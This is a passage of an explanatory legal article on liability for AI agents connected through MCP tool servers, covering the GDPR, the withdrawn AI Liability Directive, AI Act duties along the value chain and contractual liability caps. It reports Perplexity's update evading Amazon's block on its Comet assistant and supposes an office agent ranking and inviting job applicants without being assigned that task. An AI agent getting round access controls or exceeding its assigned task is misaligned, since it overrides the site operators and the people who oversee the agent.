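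Data exposed through MCP can also spread further than data exposed on an ordinary web page. If an assistant at another company retrieved the data, copies might have reached that company's host and its model provider. Neither company caused the leak, but each would have to comply with the law in handling any personal data it kept, and Asana couldn't delete the copies itself.

People whose data leaked can claim compensation under the GDPR for financial and non-financial harm. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Österreichische Post* (2023) that a claimant must have suffered actual damage, but the damage need not reach a minimum level of seriousness. A processor is liable only if it broke its own GDPR duties or ignored the controller's instructions. When a controller and a processor are both responsible, the claimant can recover the full amount from either, much as under the Product Liability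 Directive. A customer whose confidential business plans leaked would have to rely on its contract or on trade secrets law, since the GDPR protects information about people.

The result is different if the deployer runs the server itself. The volunteer who wrote the invoice server never receives the wholesaler's data, so is neither a controller nor a processor. If a bug in that server leaked suppliers' personal details, the wholesaler would have to answer to the regulator for its choice of software and its security measures. The postmark-mcp thief, by contrast, became a controller by copying other people's emails for the thief's own purposes, so the victims had a claim against the thief under the GDPR.

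The GDPR may also help the family with the photographs. Pictures of identifiable people are personal data, and accidental destruction counts as a breach just as a leak does. If the storage company had failed to take adequate security measures, the family could seek compensation for distress, even in a country whose product liability law doesn't compensate for sentimental value. Unlike a product liability claim, this one would fail if the company proved that it was not at fault.

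### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in September 2022. It would have helped people and companies suing under national law when somebody's fault had led an AI system to cause harm. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it formally withdrew it later that year.

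Under the proposal, courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about AI systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, in some cases before the claimant had sued. Courts would also have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and what the AI system did. To use this presumption, the claimant would have had to prove the fault, show that it had probably influenced the system's output, and prove that the output had caused the damage. For systems that weren't high-risk, the presumption would have applied only if the court found the link excessively difficult to prove.

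This would have mattered most to claimants like the wholesaler, which the Product Liability Directive doesn't cover. In variant B, the wholesaler might have been able to prove that the AI company tested its model carelessly, but not that better testing would have prevented this mistake. The presumption could have made up for the missing proof. But the wholesaler would still have had to prove the carelessness, and a tool for paying invoices probably isn't high-risk, so it couldn't have used the proposal's disclosure rules to do so.

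The proposal would have added little in variant A, because the host's log already shows that the wrong number came from the invoice server. The wholesaler would still have had to prove that the volunteer was careless.

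## How does the EU AI Act divide duties along the value chain?

The AI Liability Directive has been withdrawn, and the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, does little to help victims claim compensation. The regulation, in force since August 2024, sets duties for the companies that make and use AI, and public authorities enforce them with orders and fines. Someone harmed by an AI system can complain to an authority, but the Act gives them no right to sue, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026).

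*General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* (Teichmann, 2026) relies on the proposed AI Liability Directive to provide compensation for breaches of the Act, but the Commission had withdrawn the proposal before the article appeared. The main remaining route to compensation is the Product Liability Directive's presumption that a product is defective if it violates a mandatory safety rule.

### Providers, deployers and models

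Under the Act, the provider of an AI system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. This applies even if the system is free, and a company that builds an agent only for its own staff can also be a provider. A deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal, non-professional use, so a family using a home assistant is not a deployer.

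A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and developers can build it into many other products. Under the Act, whoever develops such a model and puts it on the market is also a "provider", but has different duties from the provider of an AI system. Here, "AI Act provider" means only the provider of a system.

The Act doesn't mention agents. The European Commission says in *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* that the existing definitions cover them, because an agent typically contains a general-purpose model and is itself an AI system. Nannini and colleagues conclude that an agent built on another company's model is subject to two sets of rules, one for the model and one for the system around it.

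Most tool servers are neither systems nor models in this sense. A program that looks up a record and returns it is ordinary software, so its author has no role under the Act unless the server itself contains AI.

Most of the Act's duties apply only to high-risk AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, such as a medical device, or helps keep one safe. It can also be high-risk because its intended purpose is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure. Paying suppliers is not listed, so these duties probably don't apply to the payment case. But a finance agent would be high-risk if it assessed the creditworthiness of individuals.

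The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the purposes listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for regulated products. In general, a system on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that sets up an agent in 2026 could bring it under the rules by rebuilding it in 2028.

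### A recruitment agent with three tool servers

Suppose that a hotel group buys a general office agent from a software company, which uses an AI company's model. The hotel group connects three tool servers to it:

- a CV parser that a volunteer published under an open-source licence, which extracts each applicant's qualifications and past jobs and which the hotel group runs on its own computer;
- a calendar company's remote server, which books interviews and comes with a paid subscription;
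- a ranking server that the hotel group's own programmers wrote, which scores applicants.

The personnel department then tells the agent to produce a shortlist for every vacancy. Annex III lists screening and ranking job applicants, so the finished system is high-risk. The AI Act provider must manage the system's risks, control the quality of its training data, document it, design it so that people can oversee it, and make it adequately accurate and secure. Before anyone uses the system, the provider must also complete a conformity assessment, a documented check that it meets these requirements. Providers of recruitment systems carry out this assessment themselves.

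### Who is the provider of the recruitment agent?

Article 25 contains the Act's main rules on the value chain, meaning the series of companies that contribute to an AI system. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives the wording as amended in July 2026. Under its first paragraph, a deployer or any other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
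- makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, which stays high-risk;
- changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk so that it becomes high-risk.

The Act lets a contract allocate the duties differently only when a company becomes the provider by putting its name on a system. A company that modifies or repurposes a system can't use a contract to return the provider role to its supplier.

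Which of these rules applies to the hotel group depends on how the software company sold its agent. If the software company excluded recruitment and every other high-risk use, the agent was not high-risk, and the hotel group changed its purpose by using it to rank applicants. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) reaches the same conclusion about a company that builds a recruiting tool on a general-purpose system.

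The software company's agent may have been high-risk from the start if the company did not exclude high-risk uses. Gardhouse and colleagues report that draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses in all the relevant materials, including instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if those materials otherwise indicate that such uses are feasible and foreseeable. If the agent was high-risk from the start, the software company would be the original provider, perhaps without realising it.

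Even so, the hotel group would probably take over as provider. Its ranking server determines who gets an interview, and the software company can't have tested a program that didn't exist when it sold the agent. Connecting the server would therefore be a substantial modification, unless the software company had planned for customers to add ranking tools and assessed the agent on that basis. The hotel group is the likely provider under either reading of the software company's terms, and it is also the deployer because it uses the system.

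Less organised uses are harder to classify. Schnurr describes personnel staff who rank candidates themselves but use a general assistant to summarise CVs or compare candidates' degrees. It isn't clear whether their employer has changed the assistant's purpose. If this casual use counts as a change, many employers will become providers of high-risk systems without having built anything. The Act allows providers to treat some systems for preparatory tasks as not high-risk, but not if the systems profile people, as the hotel group's agent does.

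### What does the original provider still owe?

Under the second paragraph of Article 25, the software company stops being the provider of the hotel group's particular system. It must still cooperate closely with the hotel group and give it the information and technical access it needs to comply. The July 2026 amendment specifies that this duty includes, where relevant, supplying adequate technical documentation, explaining the agent's known limitations and the ways it fails, and giving the hotel group targeted access for testing.

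The software company owes none of this if it clearly specified that customers must not turn its agent into a high-risk system. The hotel group would then have all the duties of a provider but no right under this paragraph to the documents it needs to fulfil them. Suppliers also benefit under the draft guidelines from excluding high-risk uses, so many makers of general-purpose agents will probably do so. A company that wants to build a recruitment tool should therefore read its supplier's terms before it starts.

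Schnurr points out that the Act doesn't specify what form this exclusion must take, or whether the supplier must support it with technical barriers. Effective barriers would be hard to build for a host that accepts any MCP server, since a server that scores job applicants may look much like one that scores hotel reviews. The Act also doesn't appear to require the hotel group to tell the software company about the modification, so the company may have to help a customer that has never contacted it.

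Article 25(3) covers AI that serves as a safety component of certain regulated products. If a lift manufacturer sells a lift with such a component under its own name, the manufacturer counts as the provider under the AI Act, even if another company developed the component.

### Which suppliers need a written agreement?

Article 25(4) extends duties to companies that are neither providers nor deployers. The provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies an AI system, AI model, tool, service, component or process used in it must have a written agreement. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. Third parties that make tools, services, processes or components available to the public under a free and open-source licence are exempt, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model.

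| Supplier | What it supplies | Is a written agreement with the hotel group required? |
|---|---|---|
| Software company | The agent | Yes, on the wording, even if it excluded high-risk uses |
| AI company | The model | Yes, on the wording, although the two have no contract |
| Volunteer | The CV parser | No, because of the open-source exemption |
| Calendar company | The booking service | Yes |
| Hotel group | The ranking server | No, because there is no outside supplier |

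The entry for the software company is uncertain because the fourth paragraph, unlike the second, has no opt-out. Schnurr notes that a supplier might avoid the duty to cooperate with a new provider but, as a component supplier, still have similar duties.

The calendar company needs an agreement, although the worst its server is likely to do is book an interview at the wrong time. The exemption means the volunteer doesn't need one, even though the CV parser could seriously affect who gets a job. If the parser didn't recognise foreign degrees and left those fields empty, the ranking server would score applicants who studied abroad as if they had no qualifications, and the shortlist would still look normal.

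There are good reasons for the exemption. A volunteer whose program has thousands of users can't negotiate with each of them, and might stop publishing it if the law required this. The exemption also doesn't reduce the hotel group's duties. As the AI Act provider, it must ensure that the whole system, including the parser, is accurate. It has the parser's code and can test it on CVs from many countries, which it can't do as thoroughly with a program on somebody else's computer.

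The exemption in Article 25 may also cover commercial publishers. Unlike the exemptions in the Product Liability Directive and the Cyber Resilience Act, it doesn't require the supplier to act outside business. As worded, it exempts a company that publishes a free server to attract customers, as long as the licence is open-source. However, one of the Act's recitals (the explanatory statements before its articles) would deny the Act's open-source exceptions to AI components that suppliers charge for or otherwise make money from, for example through paid support. A recital guides interpretation but can't override an article, and most tool servers aren't AI components anyway.

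Remote servers are much less likely to be exempt. The calendar company might publish its server's code under the MIT License, but the hotel group doesn't run that code. It subscribes to a service that the calendar company operates. Schnurr (2026) similarly observes in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* that web services are often free to use but usually aren't under an open-source licence. Since many MCP servers are remote-only, the exemption covers fewer tool servers than the popularity of open-source licences might suggest.

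How the Act applies is less clear when an agent connects to a service only at runtime. The provider may not know in advance that it needs an agreement, and the operator of the service may never learn that a high-risk system used it. Schnurr considers written agreements infeasible in such cases. This difficulty doesn't arise for most MCP connections, because somebody adds the server before the agent can use it. The hotel group knows which three servers its agent can reach, even if it can't predict which tool the model will choose next. The difficulty would arise if an agent searched a registry and connected to new servers by itself.

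The penalties for ignoring this paragraph are also uncertain. The Act sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching certain listed duties. These include the main duties of providers and deployers but not the written agreement. The penalty rules also apply only to "operators", a term that doesn't cover a company that only supplies a tool. A calendar company that refuses to sign the agreement may therefore lose a customer but face little other risk.

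The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees the rules on AI models, may publish voluntary model terms for these agreements. In June 2026, when Schnurr's two papers appeared, it was still preparing guidelines on the value chain and on substantial modification. The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary".

### Does adding another server make a new system?

A substantial modification is a change made after the system went on the market or into service that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A change of purpose is therefore one kind of substantial modification if the system was already high-risk. For other systems, a change of purpose falls under the third rule in Article 25(1),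 which depends on whether the new purpose makes the system high-risk.

If the hotel group replaces its calendar service with a competitor's, the change is probably routine maintenance, because it alters neither the purpose nor the treatment of applicants.

Adding a server that analyses video recordings of applicants and recommends who would fit in is probably a substantial change, because it can introduce errors and biases that the first assessment didn't cover. Schnurr gives almost the same example and considers such a change likely to be substantial if the first assessment didn't anticipate it. If the server also inferred applicants' emotions, it would probably fall under the Act's ban on emotion recognition in the workplace.

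If someone connects a server that holds employees' performance reviews and uses the agent to choose whom to promote, the agent's purpose changes. Annex III lists recruitment and promotion separately, and Schnurr thinks a move from one listed use to another can be assumed to be substantial.

An agent's classification under the Act may depend on more than the servers it connects to. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The EU AI Act and the new rules for building AI agents* describes a document summariser that somebody connects to hiring records and tells to rank applicants. The connection makes the ranking possible, but the instruction gives the summariser a new purpose. An employer that looks only at its list of connected servers could miss this change. The foundation advises teams to check an agent's classification whenever its purpose, tools, access to data or affected users change.

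A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment. If the hotel group is already the provider, it must repeat its earlier assessment. If the software company was the provider until then, the hotel group takes over that role. Under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a manufacturer need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification doesn't affect, so the new assessment may take less work than it sounds.

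Providers can avoid some reassessments by covering a range of tools in the first assessment. The hotel group could assess its agent for use with any calendar server that can only read free times and book meetings, then switch between such servers without reassessing it. It couldn't sensibly do the same for "any MCP server", because it would have nothing definite to test. Schnurr describes the breadth of the first assessment as a strategic choice, since it determines who will have to do the work later.

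Changes that somebody else makes are harder to deal with. The volunteer might release a new version of the CV parser that calculates years of experience differently. The ranking server's code would stay the same, but its scores would no longer mean what they did when the hotel group tested them.

Schnurr illustrates the problem with an invented hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates surgical risk, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm about a patient after the operation. A routine update makes the risk estimates more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, even though nobody has changed it and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

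The hotel group can protect itself from changes to the parser by keeping the old version until it has tested the new one. It cannot do this with a remote server, because the operator can change the server for all customers at once. Schnurr also suggests that the AI Office consider periodic reviews of whether a series of minor updates adds up to a substantial change.

### Duties of deployers and model providers

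Article 26 requires the deployer of a high-risk system to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, and ensure that any input data the deployer controls is relevant and representative enough for the purpose. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs, and, if the system appears to present a risk, stop using it and inform the provider. An employer must tell its workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, and the hotel group must tell applicants that it uses one in decisions about them.

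This arrangement relies on two organisations checking each other. If the software company had sold a finished recruitment agent, its instructions might have allowed only servers it had tested, and the hotel group would then have broken Article 26 by connecting others. But as both provider and deployer, the hotel group follows instructions it wrote itself, and nobody outside the group reviews its choice of servers unless an authority investigates.

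The rules for model providers have applied since 2 August 2025. Under Article 53, the AI company must document its model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of its training content. It must also give companies that build the model into AI systems enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations. A company that doesn't get this information can complain to the AI Office.

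The software company is clearly entitled to this information, and the hotel group probably is too once it becomes the provider of a system that contains the model. Server authors are not entitled to it, so the volunteer has no right to learn how the model interprets tool descriptions, even though the parser's usefulness depends on it.

Article 53 exempts providers of models released under a free and open-source licence from the documentation duties, except for the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk". Article 25 makes no exception for open models. A company that releases a smaller model under such a licence might therefore not have to provide documentation to developers in general, but still need a written agreement with each developer that uses the model in a high-risk system.

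A company that retrains somebody else's model can become a model provider. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) explains that Commission guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Few deployers will use that much. Connecting tool servers or writing instructions for an agent involves no training, so it can't make the hotel group a model provider. A company that crosses the threshold has duties only for its own modification, according to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*.

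Article 53 is also one of the few parts of the Act that matter in the payment case. If the AI company in variant B knew that its model tended to reuse old account numbers in long conversations, it arguably had to tell the software company, which could have added a check. If it didn't, the AI Office could fine it, but the wholesaler would receive none of the money.

### Do fixed roles suit agents that choose their own tools?

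Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits agents badly because it depends on authorities being able to identify a system's boundaries, risks and responsible parties when it goes on the market. But an agent's risks depend heavily on the tools and permissions it later receives. They think the people who build and maintain an agent's tools are perhaps the hardest case, because these people are often neither model providers nor AI Act providers. In those cases the Act relies mostly on contracts, and they doubt that voluntary model contract terms will get the necessary information shared.

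The Act arguably doesn't need a separate role for toolmakers, because it makes one party responsible for the whole system, including its tools. A rejected applicant can complain to an authority about the hotel group without first working out whether the parser or the ranking server was at fault, which is an advantage over the contractual claims in the payment case. But the provider can only fulfil its duty if it can examine the tools or get answers from their makers. The hotel group can examine the parser and has some bargaining power with the calendar company, but it is unlikely to get special treatment from the AI company.

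Nannini and colleagues accept that fixed roles are under strain but treat this as a practical problem for providers. They propose an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, the data it moves, the systems it connects to and the people it affects. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. On this view, existing law already implies that companies shouldn't sell such agents for high-risk purposes.

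The hotel group can manage an inventory of its three servers. An inventory would be harder to keep for an office agent if hundreds of employees can add servers to it, and even a complete list goes out of date when a server operator changes a tool. A host can deal with both problems by blocking unapproved servers and changed tools until somebody has reviewed them. This makes MCP less convenient, which is part of its appeal, but the trade-off seems reasonable for decisions about people's jobs.

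Schnurr would keep the roles but narrow their duties. Suppliers would need a written agreement only if they had a direct contract with the AI Act provider about the high-risk system. Companies further up the chain would pass information down through existing contracts. The hotel group would get information about the model from the software company, which would get it from the AI company. Suppliers could also rule out high-risk uses in their terms, unless they knew of such a use and had accepted it.

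This is more realistic than expecting every hotel group to sign an agreement with every model provider. It also prevents the high-risk rules from spreading to every web service that an agent might call. The main objection is that MCP was designed to connect programs whose makers have no contract, so a duty that depends on contracts would be missing where the protocol makes the biggest difference. A commercial server that an agent uses without any individual agreement would owe the provider nothing. (Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft were among the CERRE members that gave support or input to the series. Large suppliers like these might benefit from narrower duties, though CERRE states that the members bear no responsibility for the contents.)

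Schnurr also raises a problem that better information wouldn't solve. An agent with broad access might take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned to it. For example, a hotel manager might tell a general office agent to "sort out the vacancies in Lyon". The agent finds a folder of CVs, ranks the applicants and invites five of them to interviews. Article 25 places duties on somebody who changed the system's purpose, but neither the manager's request nor the software company's offering mentioned ranking applicants.

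The hotel group arguably made the relevant choice earlier, when it gave the agent access to the CVs and the calendar and let it work on personnel matters. This argument is fairly persuasive here, but it weakens as the access becomes more general, since almost any office agent can read documents and send email. The draft guidelines' attention to foreseeable uses would shift some responsibility back to the software company, which knows what its agent can do even if it doesn't know the customer.

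Teichmann defends the allocation of duties by role. He argues that it follows four principles, under which responsibility should go to those who control the AI, can foresee the harm, benefit from the system and can prevent the harm. He believes this allocation overburdens nobody and prevents anyone from evading responsibility by blaming others.

The recruitment agent is a difficult test for this claim. The hotel group chose the servers, knew the agent would affect applicants and saves money by using it, so three of the principles favor holding the group responsible. But a hotel group is poorly equipped to test a language model for bias. The volunteer controls the parser's published code but doesn't know about the hotel group and earns nothing from it. The volunteer and the calendar company fit none of the categories in Teichmann's list of actors, which are model providers, companies that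 adapt models, companies that build them into systems, and deployers.

In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg propose moving oversight towards the orchestration layer, the software that coordinates an agent's models and tools. In MCP this is largely the host. The host maker could block unreviewed servers for all its customers, so that each customer wouldn't have to arrange this itself. However, the host maker can't judge whether a CV parser is accurate enough for hiring hotel staff, because that requires knowing both the tool and the job. With a general-purpose host and freely chosen servers, only the hotel group is in a position to learn about both.

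## How do contracts and terms of service move the loss?

Outside the AI Act's high-risk rules, companies can largely decide by contract who bears a loss. Vendors do this with warranties, indemnities and caps. A warranty is a promise about a product, for example that it works as the manual describes. An indemnity is a promise to pay if an outsider sues the other party. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other.

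These clauses bind only the companies that agreed to them. In the payment case, six of the ten pairs of parties have no agreement at all:

| Pair | Agreement | Who bears a loss under typical terms |
|---|---|---|
| AI company and software company | Commercial contract | Software company, above a year's fees |
| Software company and wholesaler | Commercial contract | Wholesaler, above a year's fees |
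| Bank and wholesaler | Commercial contract | Wholesaler, if it authorised the payment |
| Volunteer and wholesaler | Open-source licence | Wholesaler |
| AI company and wholesaler | **Missing** | No terms apply |
| Volunteer and software company | **Missing** | No terms apply |
| Volunteer and AI company | **Missing** | No terms apply |
| Bank and any of the other three | **Missing** | No terms apply |

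### What model providers promise

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as of November 2026, apply to businesses that use its models or build them into products. Anthropic takes no responsibility for features that third parties offer through its services. It supplies the services and the model's output "as is" and doesn't promise that the output is accurate. The customer must decide whether a person should review the output, and is responsible for all activity under its account.

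Anthropic indemnifies customers only against claims that its services or their output infringe intellectual property. This protection doesn't apply to the extent that a claim arises from combining the services with another party's technology, as an agent with outside tools does. Customers also indemnify Anthropic against third-party claims related to their inputs. If the software company's host passes the volunteer's wrong account number to the model, that number is arguably one of these inputs.

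Neither side can recover lost profits or other indirect losses. Apart from the indemnities, each side's liability is limited to the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement was slightly more generous. OpenAI warranted that its services would match their documentation in all material respects, and its 12-month liability cap did not apply to gross negligence or wilful misconduct. It too disclaimed third-party services and limited its indemnity to intellectual property claims. Customers had to evaluate the model's output themselves and indemnify OpenAI against outside claims about applications built on its models. ConductAtlas, an archive that tracks companies' terms, reports in its summary *OpenAI Business Terms* that the current version took effect on 1 January 2026 and keeps the 12-month cap and the intellectual property indemnity.

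A documentation warranty would help in variant B only if the model failed to do something the documentation promised. A statement that the model can call tools isn't a promise that it will always pick the right account number.

### What a host maker leaves to its users

OpenAI also makes a host, ChatGPT. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users connect third-party apps at their own risk and are "solely responsible" for what they do through those apps. OpenAI tells users, in capital letters, not to add an app unless they know and trust the underlying application and have read its terms and privacy policy.

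A newer clause covers agents, which OpenAI calls "dots". ConductAtlas dates the clause to 30 September 2026. Under it, users are responsible for what their agents do, including any payments, and must supervise them in a way that suits the task and its possible consequences. Users must also watch their accounts and promptly report errors to the bank or payment provider.

If the software company used similar terms, the wholesaler would be in a poor position in variant C, because it had switched off approval for large payments. It would do little better in variant B, because the clause covers any action an agent takes for the user, whether the mistake was in the user's instruction or in how the model carried it out.

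### Contracts with directories

A server author who joins a vendor's directory enters a contract with that vendor, which creates one of the missing contractual relationships. But the vendor writes the terms, which mostly protect the vendor.

OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (17 December 2025) cover apps that connect to ChatGPT through MCP servers. The developer is solely responsible for the app and must indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims arising from it. OpenAI caps its own liability to the developer at $100 but does not cap the developer's liability. If the volunteer published the invoice server as a ChatGPT app and the wholesaler sued OpenAI over the bug, OpenAI could try to recover its costs from the volunteer. An unpaid author may therefore take on more risk by listing an app in a directory than by leaving the code on GitHub.

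Anthropic requires developers in its directory to warrant that they have the rights to their software and that its ordinary use is legal. An earlier version of these terms also required developers to indemnify Anthropic against claims arising from their servers. An Anthropic policy requires developers to maintain their software and fix problems within a reasonable time. This would give the volunteer a duty they wouldn't otherwise have, but they would owe it to Anthropic, and the wholesaler probably couldn't enforce it.

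Both companies also restrict what listed tools can do. OpenAI bars apps, even private connectors that are never published, from making or facilitating money transfers. Anthropic refuses such software unless it has agreed otherwise in writing. The bank's payment server would therefore break OpenAI's rules and need written permission from Anthropic. Anthropic also requires connectors for finance, law, medicine and insurance to get the user's explicit confirmation before any irreversible action. It doesn't negotiate its directory terms for standard listings.

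Independent catalogues can be stricter with their users. MCP Market's terms require users to indemnify its operator, Sitka Labs, for the behaviour of any AI system that interacts with servers they connect. The terms cap Sitka Labs' own liability at the greater of what the user paid over the previous 12 months and 100 Canadian dollars.

### What tool companies disclaim

Companies that run official tool servers may protect themselves in much the same way. ConductAtlas quotes a clause in which Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, accepts no responsibility for third-party services and gives no warranties about them. A customer's AI host would presumably count as a third-party service.

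The host maker thus disclaims responsibility for the tool, and the tool company disclaims responsibility for the host. When both products work as documented but fail together, as in the earlier example of cents and euros, the customer bears the loss unless somebody has agreed to make the parts work together.

### How much of the 40,000 euros can the wholesaler recover?

Suppose the software company charges the wholesaler 12,000 euros a year and the AI company's model costs 6,000 euros a year. Each company caps its liability at a year's fees. The volunteer charges nothing and disclaims all liability in the licence.

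The best outcome for the wholesaler would be to recover the full amount of both caps, even though it has no contract with the AI company. It would receive

12,000 + 6,000 + 0 = 18,000 euros

and still lose 22,000 euros. If the claims follow the contracts, the wholesaler can recover only 12,000 euros from the software company. The software company can then claim 6,000 from the AI company, but this replaces its own money and doesn't reach the wholesaler.

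| Party | Loss if both caps reach the wholesaler (euros) | Loss if claims follow the contracts (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesaler | 22,000 | 28,000 |
| Software company | 12,000 | 6,000 |
| AI company | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| Volunteer | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that the bank owes nothing because it carried out the order it received. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to offer to check whether the payee's name matches the account number. A bank that failed to do so might have to refund the payment.

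The wholesaler may well recover nothing from the software company either. A cap only limits a claim, so the wholesaler must first show that the company broke a promise or a legal duty. In variant A, the host and the model both worked correctly. In variant B, the model made the mistake, but terms like Anthropic's and OpenAI's require the customer to check the output.

These caps also depend on when the error happens, because they count fees already paid. If the error happened three months into the contract and the wholesaler paid monthly, the software company's cap would be 3,000 euros. Damages from a second error in the same year would normally count toward the same cap. Even a valid claim may not be worth pursuing. Anthropic's European customers, for example, must take disputes to an arbitrator in Dublin, which could easily cost more than 6,000 euros.

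### When a cap fails

A liability cap doesn't bind somebody who never agreed to it. Suppose the wholesaler's agent wrongly tells a credit agency that a supplier is insolvent, and the supplier sues the AI company. The AI company can't rely on its cap, but the supplier still needs a valid claim under the general law.

However, the AI company may be able to pass the bill on to the software company. The Anthropic and OpenAI terms described above both exempt indemnities from the cap. If the software company's indemnity covers the supplier's claim, the software company could owe the AI company the full amount, while its own claims against the AI company are usually capped at a year's fees.

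Caps can also fail when a company has behaved very badly, for example through gross negligence. This means taking far less care than anybody could reasonably expect, such as continuing to sell a host without warning buyers after several customers had reported misdirected payments. Anthropic's terms contain no exception for gross negligence, but they apply only as far as the law allows.

How far a contract can limit liability depends on which law governs it. California law governs Anthropic's contracts with customers outside Europe, and Irish law governs those with European customers. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a company can't use a contract to limit damages for wilful injury, though it can limit them for an ordinary breach of contract. If German law governed the wholesaler's contract with the software company, courts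 would generally refuse to enforce a standard term that limited liability for gross negligence, even between businesses.

### Can a company forbid agents in its terms?

A service's terms can also determine whether an agent may use it at all. The main American case concerns Perplexity, an AI search company. Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account.

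Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the store. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) recounts that Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon identify and block Comet. When Amazon blocked Comet by other means, Perplexity released an update that evaded the block, according to IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*.

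Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep its assistant out of customers' Amazon accounts while the case continued. The court reasoned that a customer's permission didn't replace Amazon's.

The Ninth Circuit lifted that order on 4 August. It was the first federal appeals court to consider how the hacking law applies to AI agents, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the result depended on how the assistant works. The assistant takes screenshots on the customer's computer and sends them to Perplexity, which returns instructions for the next step.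 The customer's computer then communicates with Amazon. The judges concluded that the customer, not Perplexity, had probably "accessed" Amazon's computers, so Amazon was unlikely to win under either law.

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). But the August ruling was preliminary and left contract and tort claims open.

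Amazon has since turned to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September accusing Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. A day earlier, Amazon had started blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant. Muse users saw a notice that "continued access by an unauthorized AI agent" broke conditions that Amazon's customers had agreed to. No final judgment in the Perplexity case appears to have been reported.

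AI companies restrict automated access too. Anthropic bars bots and scripts from its consumer services unless they use an API key (a code that identifies an approved program) or have other permission.

The August ruling gives less protection to some MCP products than to Comet. According to Cooley, the judges suggested that an AI company might itself "access" a website if its own servers communicated directly with the site. An MCP host does this when it runs on its maker's servers and calls a remote tool server. But the operator of an official tool server has usually invited agents in and issued access tokens, so a dispute is more likely to be about whether an agent broke the conditions of its token.

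Contract law also changes who is at fault. The customer accepted Amazon's conditions, so the customer may be the one who breaks them by sending an agent. If the wholesaler's agreement with its bank required a person to confirm every payment, switching off approval in variant C would break that agreement and weaken any claim against the bank.

### Do AI contracts promise less than other software contracts?

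A widely repeated figure suggests that contracts do move the loss. In *Navigating AI Vendor Contracts and the Future of Law*, a post for Stanford Law School's CodeX centre, Mack reports that 17% of AI contracts contained a warranty that the product would comply with its documentation, compared with 42% of contracts for SaaS ("software as a service", which customers use online by subscription).

The data came from TermScout, a company that certifies contracts and so benefits if customers worry about unfair terms. Mack acknowledges having only limited access to the data. The post describes "a sampling" of AI contracts but gives neither the sample size nor the selection method.

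Mack's figures for AI contracts (17%, 33%, 38%, 88% and 92%) may come from as few as 24 contracts. That is the smallest sample that could produce all five percentages (4, 8, 9, 21 and 22 out of 24), though larger samples could produce them too. If only four of 24 contracts had the warranty, the true share could plausibly lie anywhere from about 5% to 37%, even if the contracts had been a random sample.

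The figure is also getting old. State of AI, an anonymous website, dates the post to March 2025 and repeats its numbers. PYMNTS's *Enterprise SaaS Contracts Are Secret AI Training Licenses* repeats another number from the same data, so neither adds independent evidence. TermScout's *We Don't Score AI Clauses (Yet). Here's Why* explains that the company doesn't yet score AI clauses because the market has no settled benchmarks for them.

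The direction of the gap is plausible, but the exact numbers aren't very reliable. Each contract also counts equally, regardless of how many customers it covers, so a small vendor's form affects the numbers as much as OpenAI's. OpenAI offered the documentation warranty in 2025, but Anthropic's current terms don't include it.

AI and SaaS contracts differ less on liability caps. Mack found caps in 88% of AI contracts and 81% of SaaS contracts, and TermScout describes a cap of 12 months' fees as the norm for SaaS. The small recoveries in the payment case therefore result mostly from terms that AI vendors copied from ordinary software contracts.

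### Should vendors be responsible for tools they don't control?

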